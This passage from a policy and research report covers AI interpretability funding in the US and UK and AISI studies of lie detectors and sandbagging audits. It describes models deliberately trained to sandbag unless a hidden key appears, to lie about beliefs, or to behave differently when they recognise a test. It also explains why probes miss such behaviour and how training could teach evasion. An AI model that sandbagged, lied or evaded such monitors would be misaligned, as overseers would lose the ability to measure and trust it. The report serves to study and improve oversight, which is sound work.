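The closest match to the Action Plan's wording comes from advice on a separate document, the research strategic plan. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, urged agencies to fund risky projects that could bring "fundamental advances in AI robustness, reliability, interpretability, and explainability", partly on national security grounds (CNAS, 2025). A month later the White House asked for "fundamental advancements in AI interpretability, control, and robustness" in that plan. The White House drafters may have read the CNAS paper, but "fundamental advances" is a stock phrase in research policy, so they could easily have arrived at it independently.

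Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came closest to claiming influence on the plan. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes the company's statement that many of the recommendations "reflect Anthropic's response" to the request for comments. The statement covers many recommendations at once, and "reflect" may only mean that the two documents agree. Anthropic went on to describe an "alignment" between them.

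These documents show that groups had asked the government for interpretability research before it made the research a priority, but not whose request influenced the decision. The idea was common enough that the plan's agreement with any one group is weak evidence of that group's influence. The choice of a defense agency to lead the work is more distinctive. FAS, by contrast, had wanted a public-private partnership and had presented it as a way to promote trustworthy AI.

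### Praise for the research, complaints about secrecy

Groups concerned with AI safety welcomed the interpretability section, even when they disliked other parts of the plan. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published their reactions within days. One of them, Joe O'Brien, called the section "great to see" and hoped that agencies would also address problems that industry neglects, such as how multiple AI agents interact.

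In ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan*, Brandie Nonnecke wrote that a call for "major investment" in interpretability, control and robustness was "at the heart" of the plan. That description is generous, because the section provides no funding. Nonnecke was more critical of the proposals to limit AI funding for states with burdensome AI laws and to buy only "objective" language models.

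Oscar Delaney of IAPS complained that the plan was "relatively light on transparency from domestic AI developers". Delaney was particularly concerned about models that companies use internally, and suggested legal protection for employees who report imminent risks. Funding research doesn't solve this problem, because outside researchers can't use white-box methods on a model that a company keeps to itself. Disclosure is also a poor substitute for interpretability research, because companies can only disclose what they know and, if the White House is right, developers often don't know why their models behave as they do.

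Many AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and people can check this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of trouble. O'Brien and another IAPS researcher, Oliver Guest, proposed that the United States and China might agree to keep this reasoning readable, because an AI system outside anyone's control would threaten both countries. They thought the plan's focus on winning a race with China played down that shared danger.

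Democrats in Congress made a broader complaint at a House hearing on January 14, 2026. Representative Zoe Lofgren said that the plan "only minimally addresses the risks of AI" (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). Representative Don Beyer argued that if even the best computer scientists don't know exactly how neural networks work, nobody can know where the technology will go. Representative George Whitesides asked Kratsios about AI systems that improve themselves. Kratsios replied that the government should fund researchers working on such issues, but that regulating "hypothetical harms" could do more harm than good.

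The interpretability section likewise proposes research and puts no obligation on developers. Whether that is enough depends largely on how soon the research succeeds. A research program may take years to produce a better method for testing models, and in the meantime a rule can require companies to test them before release with existing methods.

### Money and staff at NSF and NIST

Research depends on the agencies that fund and conduct it, and in 2025 the administration was trying to shrink two of the three agencies it had named for the DARPA-led program.

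For fiscal year 2026, the administration proposed cutting NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Representative Haley Stevens said at the January hearing that it also proposed cutting $325 million and 500 laboratory jobs at NIST, which houses CAISI. Congress rejected most of these cuts. The appropriations act that President Trump signed on January 23, nine days after the hearing, gave NSF $8.75 billion and did not make the proposed cut to NIST.

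Representative Suhas Subramanyam told the hearing that NIST had already fired more than 400 people and that NSF had lost over a third of its staff. Kratsios was not familiar with the NIST dismissals, but he defended the administration's budget by saying that AI was "the one area" where it had kept proposed funding consistent.

Both accounts may be accurate, but we can learn little about interpretability from either. An agency can protect its AI budget and still lose the people who choose reviewers and manage grants. The AI budget also covers much more than the study of AI. At the hearing, Kratsios was most excited about the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up science by applying AI to government data and experiments.

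Some of the spending that followed the plan may help interpretability researchers indirectly. NSF committed $75 million and the chip maker NVIDIA $77 million to a project at the Allen Institute for AI that will build open models for science. The White House noted in the plan that academics often need a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments. But an open model only gives researchers something to study, and the House committee's paper presents the project as support for science in general.

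CAISI's position was also difficult, because no statute guaranteed its existence, even though the plan names it 17 times by IAPS's count. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the hearing, said a forthcoming bill would provide that guarantee. In December 2025 the center was looking for outside experts and expanding to carry out 17 tasks from the plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. Its allocation of $10 million a year comes to less than $600,000 per task, even if it did nothing else. Kratsios wanted it to concentrate on standards and the science of measuring models, so interpretability was unlikely to come first.

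The dispute then moved to the next budget. In July 2026, Kratsios told lawmakers that total federal research funding was set to decline in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). The $5 billion is for AI in scientific research, which again need not include research on how AI works.

### The strategic plan and the hackathon

By December 2026, there was no public sign that the government had completed the strategic plan or the hackathon, though neither clearly needed new funding from Congress.

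Work on the strategic plan had begun before the Action Plan. In April 2025 NSF asked the public for ideas for what it then called the 2025 strategic plan. The House committee's paper from January 2026 mentions that request but no later step. In *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, written testimony for the hearing, Kratsios (2026) reported "tremendous progress" on removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting technology. The testimony does not mention interpretability, the strategic plan or the hackathon, and nobody raised any of them by name in the questions that followed.

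The most thorough later check is the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of public evidence up to August 27, 2026. The auditors judged that the administration had completed seven of the plan's 103 recommendations, had partly implemented 54, and was working on nine. They could not verify the other 33 from public sources. Their published account discusses neither the strategic plan nor the hackathon.

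The auditors found the most progress on recommendations that a department could satisfy by issuing a document, and less on those that required appropriations or sustained coordination between agencies. This may explain what happened to the hackathon, which required five government bodies to cooperate with none of them in charge. It doesn't explain the missing strategic plan, since that is a document OSTP had the authority to publish.

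In August 2026, OSTP published a related document, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026). It meets a legal requirement for a research strategy to support the president's national security strategy, and it makes AI and autonomy one of three priorities for military advantage. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) reported that an appendix divides AI and autonomy into 12 subfields, including "interpretability and control" and "adversarial robustness and AI security". The administration was therefore still including interpretability in its research strategy a year after the Action Plan. But the list also includes swarm intelligence and robotics, and OSTP describes the subfields as illustrations of scope, so the list gives little indication of how much money interpretability should get.

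OSTP also promised a more detailed strategy for each technology in the appendix. A strategy for AI could serve part of the strategic plan's purpose by specifying which interpretability problems agencies should fund, though probably only those that matter for national security. Until that strategy is published, university researchers can quote the Action Plan in grant applications, but the plan itself has no funding they can apply for. Of its three recommendations on interpretability, only the one for a DARPA-led program had visibly led to funding by December 2026.

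## The UK Alignment Project: what it asked for and what it funded, 2025 to 2026

On July 30, 2025, a week after the White House published its AI Action Plan, the British government launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on building AI systems that do what people intend. The fund had over £15 million and opened for applications the same day, whereas the interpretability section of the American plan came with no money. Interpretability was one of about a dozen subjects the fund covered. AISI, which runs the fund, announced the first 60 awards in February 2026.

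### Backers and terms

AISI's public-sector partners at the launch were the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the national funder UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British agency with a larger AI safety program. The industry partners were Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS. The other backers were the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. The UK government's press release for the launch, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, lists three kinds of support: grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in AWS computing credits, and private investment for companies that want to sell alignment research.

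Most grants were to be between £50,000 and £1 million, though the backers could pay more, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Universities, nonprofits and companies anywhere in the world could apply. The default project length was one year, and most projects were expected to take between six months and two years, according to the institute's *How to apply*.

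AISI kept more control than funders of basic research often do. It pays recipients monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, and reviews a final report to check whether they delivered what they promised. These terms resemble DARPA's milestones, although the researchers propose their own projects. Payment in arrears can be awkward for a small nonprofit that has to pay salaries first, so AISI allows one advance payment in exceptional cases.

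Each shortlisted applicant also worked with a "research sponsor", an expert who spent four weeks helping to improve the proposal. A separate panel then judged the revised proposal, so sponsors did not mark work they had helped to write.

### Two goals and a dozen disciplines

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals, which are to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, even if they try to, and to design systems that don't try. If a company lets an AI agent edit its software, for example, a monitor that stops the agent from deleting security logs serves the first goal, and training that removes any tendency to delete them serves the second. Interpretability research could help with both, since a probe could act as the monitor and researchers could inspect the trained model for signs that the tendency remains.

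AISI sorted its research questions by discipline so that an economist, for example, could go straight to the problems in economics. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists information theory and cryptography first, followed by computational complexity, game theory, probability, learning theory, reinforcement learning and cognitive science. Interpretability is eighth, before more practical subjects such as benchmark design. The order runs roughly from theoretical to empirical, so interpretability's position doesn't indicate its priority. AISI also warned applicants not to treat the amount of detail on a subject as a sign of its importance.

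One outside reader called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad" in the forum post *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*. This was partly deliberate. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the AI Security Institute explained that it had concentrated on areas it thought the AI safety community "currently underrates". Two of the fund's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praised its pursuit of "provable guarantees" in statements published by the institute. A provable guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system will behave in a certain way. Interpretability research usually produces experimental evidence, which is weaker but easier to get for a model that already exists.

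### The four interpretability problems

#### Lie detection

AISI asks whether people can tell when an AI system is lying, and whether methods that work on current models will work on later ones. Several of its questions concern the lie-detector weaknesses described earlier. For example, a probe may track what the user believes, or training may teach a model to evade the probe.

UK AISI also asks whether a group of detectors would do better than a single probe. Suppose each of three probes misses 10% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest statements, and their mistakes are independent. If the group flags a statement only when at least two probes do, it misses 2.8% of lies and wrongly flags 0.7% of honest statements. But the mistakes probably won't be independent if the probes were trained on the same examples. If every lie in those examples was implausible, all three may have learned to detect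 implausibility, and would then miss the same plausible lies.

It is also unclear whether sophisticated deception is easier to detect from a model's activations. A model that maintains an elaborate lie may have to represent both the truth and the false story, which could give a probe more to find. AISI suggests studying models trained to keep a secret to see whether the training makes white-box methods more effective. If it does, probes may work best on the lies that are hardest to expose by questioning, and an inspector would want to use both methods.

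#### Methods for future models

Current methods may require too much compute or be too unreliable for future models. AISI wants researchers to reduce the compute needed to train sparse autoencoders and to fix known faults, such as features that fail to activate in some cases where they should. It also suggests automating more of the work. Anthropic has described AI agents that audit a model's behavior, and AISI asks whether "interpretability agents" could also find the internal cause of strange behavior and correct it. Someone would still have to check the agents' explanations, since the agents could mistake a correlate for a cause.

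A harder problem is that future systems may use concepts that people don't have. AISI proposes studying this now in narrow systems that already exceed human ability, such as chess programs. A chess program might have a feature for a type of position that no grandmaster recognizes. Researchers couldn't name the feature by looking at examples, but they could change it and see how the program's choice of moves changed.

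Researchers often interpret a language model's features by highlighting the words on which they are active. This becomes difficult if a model does much of its reasoning in internal numbers rather than in words. AISI asks for evidence that sparse autoencoders and similar methods could still work on such a model. Reasoning this way would also remove the written chain of thought that some American commentators wanted to keep readable.

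#### Interventions on a model's internals

AISI wants methods for changing a model's activations reliably enough to use in safety testing, for example to control refusals. To find out whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, testers may use a version without the safety training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. If that version still refuses some requests, testers could wrongly conclude that the model isn't able to help. Researchers might be able to suppress the remaining refusals by changing the activations that cause them.

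Another use is to change what a model represents as true. Testers who want to know how a model behaves when nobody is watching normally have to invent a situation and hope it is convincing. If they could find the activations that represent "this is a test" and change them, a less convincing situation might be enough. But the changed activations may be ones no real input would produce, so any misbehavior that follows may be weak evidence of how the model behaves in actual use.

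AISI suggests changing the prompt as an alternative. One way to write the problem is to start with a test prompt x₀ and look for a new prompt x that minimizes

a(x) + λ·d(x, x₀)

Here a(x) measures how strongly the model's test-awareness feature responds to the new prompt, d(x, x₀) measures how much the meaning has changed, and λ sets the penalty for changing it. If λ is zero, the search may return gibberish that doesn't look like a test but is useless as one. If λ is very large, the search returns the original prompt. With a useful value, the search might replace an obviously invented company name and add some realistic clutter while leaving the task alone. The model then runs unaltered, so its behavior is easier to interpret than after steering.

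#### Finding the situations in which a model misbehaves

The last problem, which AISI calls "eliciting bad contexts", is to use the information inside a model to construct situations in which it would behave maliciously. It resembles trigger reconstruction in IARPA's TrojAI program, where investigators searched for a small patch that changed a classifier's answer. Here, however, there may be no planted trigger, and researchers may not know what kind of misbehavior to look for.

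In one possible approach, researchers would start with a single prompt and look for changes to the activations that bring out hidden behavior. They would then search for ordinary text that produces similar activations. If this worked, developers could include such situations in training, which would make training more like actual use and good behavior more likely to carry over. A search that finds nothing would be much less informative, because the model may be safe or the method may have missed something.

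### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Researchers had six weeks to apply. The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI's timetable allowed one week for the first assessment, which works out to more than 100 applications a day if it kept to the schedule. First-stage applicants had up to 500 words to describe the problem and their solution. AISI judged the applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101.

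AISI had planned to make its decisions in November 2025. It announced 60 awards, in eight countries, on February 20, 2026. At most 7.5% of applicants won a grant. About one applicant in eight reached the shortlist, and 59% of those won a grant.

By February the fund had grown to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £12 million increase, and the other new backers included Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the money as "now available". By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* stated that more than £27 million "were awarded" to over 60 projects in the first round.

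Both statements can be right. In February AISI was still planning a second round, so it may have been holding back some of the money. The August statement refers specifically to the first round, so the best reading is that the £27 million was available in February and AISI had committed all of it by August. The change from 60 projects to "over 60" also suggests that AISI made a few more awards in between. Since AISI pays in arrears, recipients will not yet have received everything they were awarded.

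If the full £27 million went to 60 projects, the mean grant was £450,000, near the middle of the advertised range. The mean in cash may have been lower. If the total includes £5 million of computing credits, for example, it was about £367,000. That is well below the roughly $1 million average for the first awards from NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, but AISI funded more than five times as many projects.

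### What the grants are for

AISI did not break down the awards by research area in its announcement. It listed mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science as examples of the fields covered, but not interpretability. AISI and the recipients have described at least six of the projects. One of the six clearly counts as interpretability, if the term covers only projects with a main aim of explaining a model's behavior, from its internals or from systematic tests. Six projects are too few to estimate the share of interpretability work among all 60, especially since AISI chose three of them to show the range of its portfolio.

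The one qualifying project is at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in Germany, where Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping lead work on test awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. The ELLIS Institute (2026) said the grant would pay for five full-time researchers for two years, but did not give the amount. The team plans to release benchmarks, probing methods, steering software and recipes for "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it.

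The team could train a model to act differently when it recognizes a test, find the activations that distinguish the two cases, and change them to see whether the behavior changes. But as with TrojAI's planted trojans, a probe that works on these models may not work on one whose flaw developed without anyone deliberately training it in.

This project closely matches what AISI asked for. The agenda cites earlier work by Abdelnabi on test awareness and by Geiping on models that reason without words, so in this case the fund supported researchers who were already working on the agenda's questions.

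#### Scientist AI

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, received a grant for a system called Scientist AI. The project aims to build a model whose reasoning is easier to inspect, rather than to explain the reasoning of an existing model.

Part of the Scientist AI system tracks where web text came from and how trustworthy it is. An ordinary language model learns from factual articles and angry forum posts in much the same way. Scientist AI might instead treat a post as evidence that somebody made a claim, without assuming the claim is true. LawZero hopes this will also keep the model from picking up undesirable behavior from what people write.

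In another part, one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should give it less reason to deceive. The components communicate in ordinary language, so people can read their exchange, but each still does its own calculations in numbers. A message could leave out the real basis for a judgment, so researchers may need white-box methods to check that the messages are faithful.

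Bengio is also on the Alignment Project's advisory board. Under AISI's published selection procedure, reviewers, a panel and the funders make the decision. The procedure does not mention the advisory board.

#### Training, incentives and preferences

Besides Scientist AI, AISI featured a project on making training more predictable, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford University. Many settings of a network's weights can fit the training data equally well, and it is hard to predict which one ordinary training will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. Researchers could in principle use that distribution to estimate how often training will produce each kind of solution, then adjust the procedure to favor aligned ones. The team will test whether this works at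 a meaningful scale. If it does, it would help explain how a model came to have its weights, though researchers would still need other methods to learn what those weights do.

In another featured project, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT apply mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives shape behavior. They ask, among other things, what an AI system should remember. Unlike an employer with a human worker, a developer can erase a conversation from an AI system's memory, and might do so to influence how the system behaves. Bergemann and Morris have since written a working paper with Andrew Koh on governing an agent whose abilities and aims are partly hidden, according to Knowledge Problem's *What Transactive Energy Already Knows*. This approach is useful when nobody can explain the system, so it is closer to a substitute for interpretability than an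 example of it.

Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more grants. Benjamin Van Roy is developing a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. John Duchi leads a project with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari on the data an AI agent needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences. Both projects address why a system might end up with the wrong aims, but neither is described as examining a particular model's internals for such aims.

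Some of these projects could still help interpretability researchers. They might, for instance, use a good theory of how misalignment arises to decide which models to inspect first. But the Alignment Project's total spending does not measure British spending on interpretability.

### The second round that did not open

When AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it said applications for another round would open that summer. By August it had closed applications and said it was "unlikely" to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

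AISI gave no reason. The simplest explanation is that the first round used the whole £27 million, so a second would have required new contributions. This fits OpenAI's statement that its gift would let the fund support more of the teams that had already passed review. But AISI may also have changed its priorities or wanted to see results first, and nothing it has published rules this out.

No named program has replaced the second round. AISI directed researchers to its general grants page, *Grants*, which describes two schemes, both older than the Alignment Project. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for work on AI safety and security, including misuse and cyberattacks. The other scheme, for research on how AI could disrupt systems such as hospitals and energy grids, had already chosen its 20 projects and closed. The Challenge Fund might support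 a small interpretability project, but its maximum grant is less than half the Alignment Project's apparent mean.

The change matters most to applicants who narrowly missed the first round. AISI turned down 41 shortlisted proposals after each had gone through four weeks of work with a research sponsor. In a second round, these applicants could have revised their proposals and tried again within months.

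### Size and company money

The forum post that called the agenda broad also said that £15 million "doesn't seem huge" and suggested that it was less than Open Philanthropy spends on AI safety in a year. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the fund only with Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight projects, which it put at about $12 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, is also Transformer's main funder. The British fund began with about $20 million and grew to roughly $36 million at the same exchange rate. Even spread over two years, the larger sum is more per year than Open Philanthropy was giving to this kind of research.

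The fund was large for its field, but the field was small. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, called alignment "under-resourced" at the launch and said that progress was too slow compared with AI development. A single round of grants can't do much about this, and a two-year project may finish after several new generations of models have appeared. The stronger complaint is that AISI's change of plan in 2026 made it harder to expect the funding to last, and a university can hire a doctoral student for four years only if it expects that.

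The other objection is that AI companies help pay for research that might embarrass them. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS are also backers. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) discussed the new contributions alongside questions about Britain's digital sovereignty, its ability to run its own technology without depending on foreign companies.

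OpenAI said its contribution would not influence the choice of projects, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The timing partly supports this, because OpenAI's backing became public only when AISI announced the winners. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, also gave a reasonable argument for paying outsiders, saying the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

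The fund's rules could do more to protect against funders' influence. The panel had to be independent of the research sponsors who had helped applicants, but each funder could score applications by its own criteria. A company could therefore favor research that suits it without breaking any rule. Zico Kolter, one of the fund's advisers, sits on OpenAI's board, a link that existed before OpenAI gave any money. None of this shows that a company changed a decision, and the choice of projects on economics and learning theory doesn't look like an attempt to protect anyone's products. AISI could settle much of the doubt by publishing which funder paid for each project and how the funders scored it.

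The companies could help interpretability researchers most by giving access to their models' internals. AISI offers grant recipients computing time, which they can use for white-box studies of open models, and credits for using commercial models through their ordinary interfaces. The support AISI lists does not include access to the activations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models.

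## What research funded or done by the UK institute has found

AISI's staff began publishing on white-box methods before the institute offered any grants for alignment research. On July 10, 2025, AISI explained on its blog why it was working on "white box control", and its grant program, the Alignment Project, opened 20 days later. Staff then used open models, whose activations anyone can read, to test detectors for sandbagging and lying. The white-box methods picked up some of the hidden behavior, but not reliably enough for an auditor to depend on them. The Alignment Project's grantees, whose awards AISI announced in February 2026, have had much less time to produce results.

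### Catching models that underperform on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to see whether auditors could tell sandbagging models from ordinary ones. Ten of the 13 authors were at AISI, and the others were at Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. It trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to do worse than they could on certain tests unless the input contained a hidden key. Each had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test with the key, to prove that it still had the ability. The other three models were harmless, but the red team gave them features that might mislead an auditor. Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model doing badly.

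A blue team of about the same size had to identify which models were sandbagging without knowing how the red team had trained them. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes for deception. In a second phase, with 80 more hours, it could also train the models on up to 16 correct answers per test. The table gives the blue team's estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

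| Model | What it really was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Ordinary | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Ordinary | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Ordinary | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase the blue team caught Oak, one of the two sandbaggers, but raised false alarms on all three ordinary models. It called Cedar, the sandbagger it missed, "the only model that should be deployed". Its success with Oak was partly luck, because the team was most suspicious of Oak's results on a set of reasoning puzzles, where Oak wasn't sandbagging, and less suspicious of the hacking challenges, where it was. In the second phase the team caught Cedar and cleared Maple but reversed its correct verdict on Oak. It was right about two models out of five, slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average.

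Reading transcripts failed mainly because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a real, weaker model, so Cedar's wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. In an easier practice round, where the red team made little effort, black-box methods had mostly worked, though they missed one sandbagger.

The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger on many tests, and Taylor and colleagues think the blue team would have done somewhat better by relying on them. The team didn't trust the probes because they also responded to double negatives, which the red team had made both Baobab and Oak prone to using. It was also hard to tell what a high score meant or how high a score had to be to raise suspicion. An auditor in this position may have a correct reading but no way of knowing that it is correct. The rules also favored probes in one respect, because they didn't let the red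 team train its models to evade white-box detectors.

The method that worked best was training a sandbagger on a single correct answer from the test in question. This restored full ability in every sandbagger, though it did not help explain the model. It was less effective for detecting sandbagging, because some ordinary models improved too. The blue team also ran out of time, so it never trained Yew or tried the method on the hacking challenges, where later analysis suggests it would have detected Oak's sandbagging.

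Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training now to remove possible sandbagging, while research on detection continues. That is sensible if the aim is to measure the most a model can do. But a model that was hiding an ability poses a different kind of risk from one that only needed practice, and an evaluator can't tell them apart if both improve with training.

After the contest, the two teams together tried sparse autoencoders, probes trained specifically on sandbagging, and adding noise to the activations. All three showed promise, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. The contest had one blue team and ten models, counting the practice round, which is too few to estimate a detection rate. The results also may not carry over to models that sandbag for their own reasons, which might be easier to catch if they reason in writing about their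 strategy, or harder if they resist retraining.

### Four lie detectors and 31 models

In June 2026 three AISI researchers published a larger study of lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared four detectors:

- A second AI model reads the first one's chain of thought and its answer, and judges whether it lied.
- An older linear probe, the Apollo probe, averages its score over the activations for the whole answer.
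- A classifier asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspected lie and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards yes or no.
- A new probe, Did-You-Lie, asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at the moment it says yes or no.

The last of these combines questioning with activation monitoring. UK AISI had listed this combination in its research agenda as an idea it hadn't seen anyone try. To train the probe, the researchers asked models which country a famous city is in. They told each model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. A denial of lying could therefore follow either the truth or a lie, so the probe had to learn something besides whether the model denied lying.

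The researchers first tested models they had told to lie. They used about 5,000 trivia answers and 31 open models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion weights. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. AISI had asked whether lie detectors would keep working as models improve, and these results are encouraging for lies told on instruction.

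They then tested 13 models that they had trained to lie without being told to. One kind, for example, assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The table compares the three detectors that don't read the chain of thought. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUC, told to lie | AUC, trained to lie |
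|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On the models trained to lie, the Apollo probe's AUC of 0.75 means that it still tended to score lies higher than honest statements, but its classifications were almost worthless, probably because of the threshold. The researchers had set it so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary chatbot answers, and a threshold that suits those answers may not suit a different model talking about a different subject.

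An earlier problem with thresholds affected the Apollo probe, which was reported to catch at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest statements. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2%.

The probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers prompted a model to keep the user's gender secret, instead of training it to, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85. This probe therefore probably failed because of the training, not the type of lie. The other two detectors were close to chance even with the prompt, which suggests that they don't transfer to this type of lie.

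#### What a clean result is worth

Cooney and colleagues describe two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector gives auditors one useful clue among several, and the strong hope is that it supports claims such as "we are 95% sure that this model does not believe it has a certain goal". They conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach but the weak one is still plausible.

Suppose a detector flags 1% of honest statements and catches 31% of lies, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.65, the same as the Did-You-Lie probe's. Suppose also that an auditor thinks a model's denial is equally likely to be honest or a lie. If the detector flags the denial, the chance that it is a lie rises from 50% to 0.31/(0.31 + 0.01), or about 97%. If the detector doesn't flag it, the chance that it is honest rises from 50% to only 0.99/(0.99 + 0.69), or about 59%. For the auditor to be 95%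 sure that an unflagged denial is honest, the detector would have to catch about 95% of lies while still flagging only 1% of honest statements.

An alarm from such a detector would be worth investigating, provided the 1% false-alarm rate held for the model being tested. But a safety argument usually relies on the absence of an alarm. Even when the lies were told on instruction, the best probe on one strong open model, GLM 5.1, reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 after heavy tuning.

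The remaining detector, the AI judge, scored 0.82 on the trained liars. That was by far the best result, but the way the researchers chose their test cases favored the judge.

### Why it is hard to know whether a lie detector works

To score a lie detector, researchers need statements that they know are lies. Cooney and colleagues count a model's false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false, so researchers must establish what the model believes as well as whether its answer is wrong.

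#### Lies told on instruction

The easy way to collect examples of a model lying is to ask it a question neutrally, check that it answers correctly, and then tell it to lie. If it answers Paris the first time and Rome the second, it is reasonable to label the second answer a lie. But every lie collected this way follows an instruction to lie, so a probe can score well by detecting the instruction.

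von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, checked eight existing probes for this kind of mistake. In one of their tests, they asked a model to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. They then compared the probe's scores for "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. A probe that had learned to recognize truth should prefer the first, and a probe that had learned to recognize obedience should prefer the second. Another test used examples that made a false answer more likely than a true one, and a third gave the model a character who privately believed something false. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests.

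The researchers also built a simple linear probe that passed all three, so better training data can fix at least some of these faults. But they could only test for confusions they had thought of. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* reports a similar problem from a lie-detection contest, in which all five linear probes gave significantly inverted results on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

Role-play makes it unclear which statements should be labelled as lies, such as when a model told to be a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat. Von Klinski and colleagues count this as a lie, because the statement contradicts what the model says in its usual role as an assistant and could mislead a user just as badly. Cooney and colleagues are more cautious, because a model playing a part may sincerely adopt the part's beliefs for the moment. If it does, a detector that doesn't flag the statement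 may be right, although von Klinski and colleagues' standard would still count this as an error.

#### Lies instilled by training

Researchers can train a model to lie instead of instructing it to. However, a model trained to say that the sky is green may still believe that it is blue, in which case it is lying. It may also have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned to produce the words as a reflex, with no belief involved.

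Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of open models that researchers had trained for experiments of this sort, and found limited evidence of the hidden belief in most of them. This casts doubt on both negative and positive results from earlier experiments. If a probe found nothing in these models, it may have failed or there may have been no lie to find, and if it found something, it may have detected a side effect of the training.

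As a check on their own 13 models, the researchers kept only the lies for which the model's chain of thought showed that it knew the truth. They also tested some of the models with questions that drew on the belief indirectly. For instance, they asked the model that assumed its user was a woman to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective changes with the speaker's gender. The answers matched the assumed gender in 60% of such cases for one base model and 78% for a newer one. These figures are stronger evidence of the belief than they may look, because many of the questions also have acceptable answers that don't depend on it.

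#### A circular test

To confirm that a test case is a lie, researchers must show that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself lie detection. They can therefore build test cases only from lies that they can expose in some other way. In AISI's study, they exposed the lies by reading the chain of thought. The AI judge also reads the chain of thought, so its score of 0.82 is hard to interpret. The study leaves out lies by models that write down nothing incriminating, where white-box methods would be most useful.

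Other researchers who use AISI's models face the same restriction to lies whose motive is visible in the chain of thought. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares its probes with Did-You-Lie on the seven kinds of liar that AISI trained. Its training data are far more varied, with 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, whereas AISI used questions about cities. But the comparison includes only lies with a visible motive, so a better score would not show that a probe can catch the others.

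#### Staged lies and real ones

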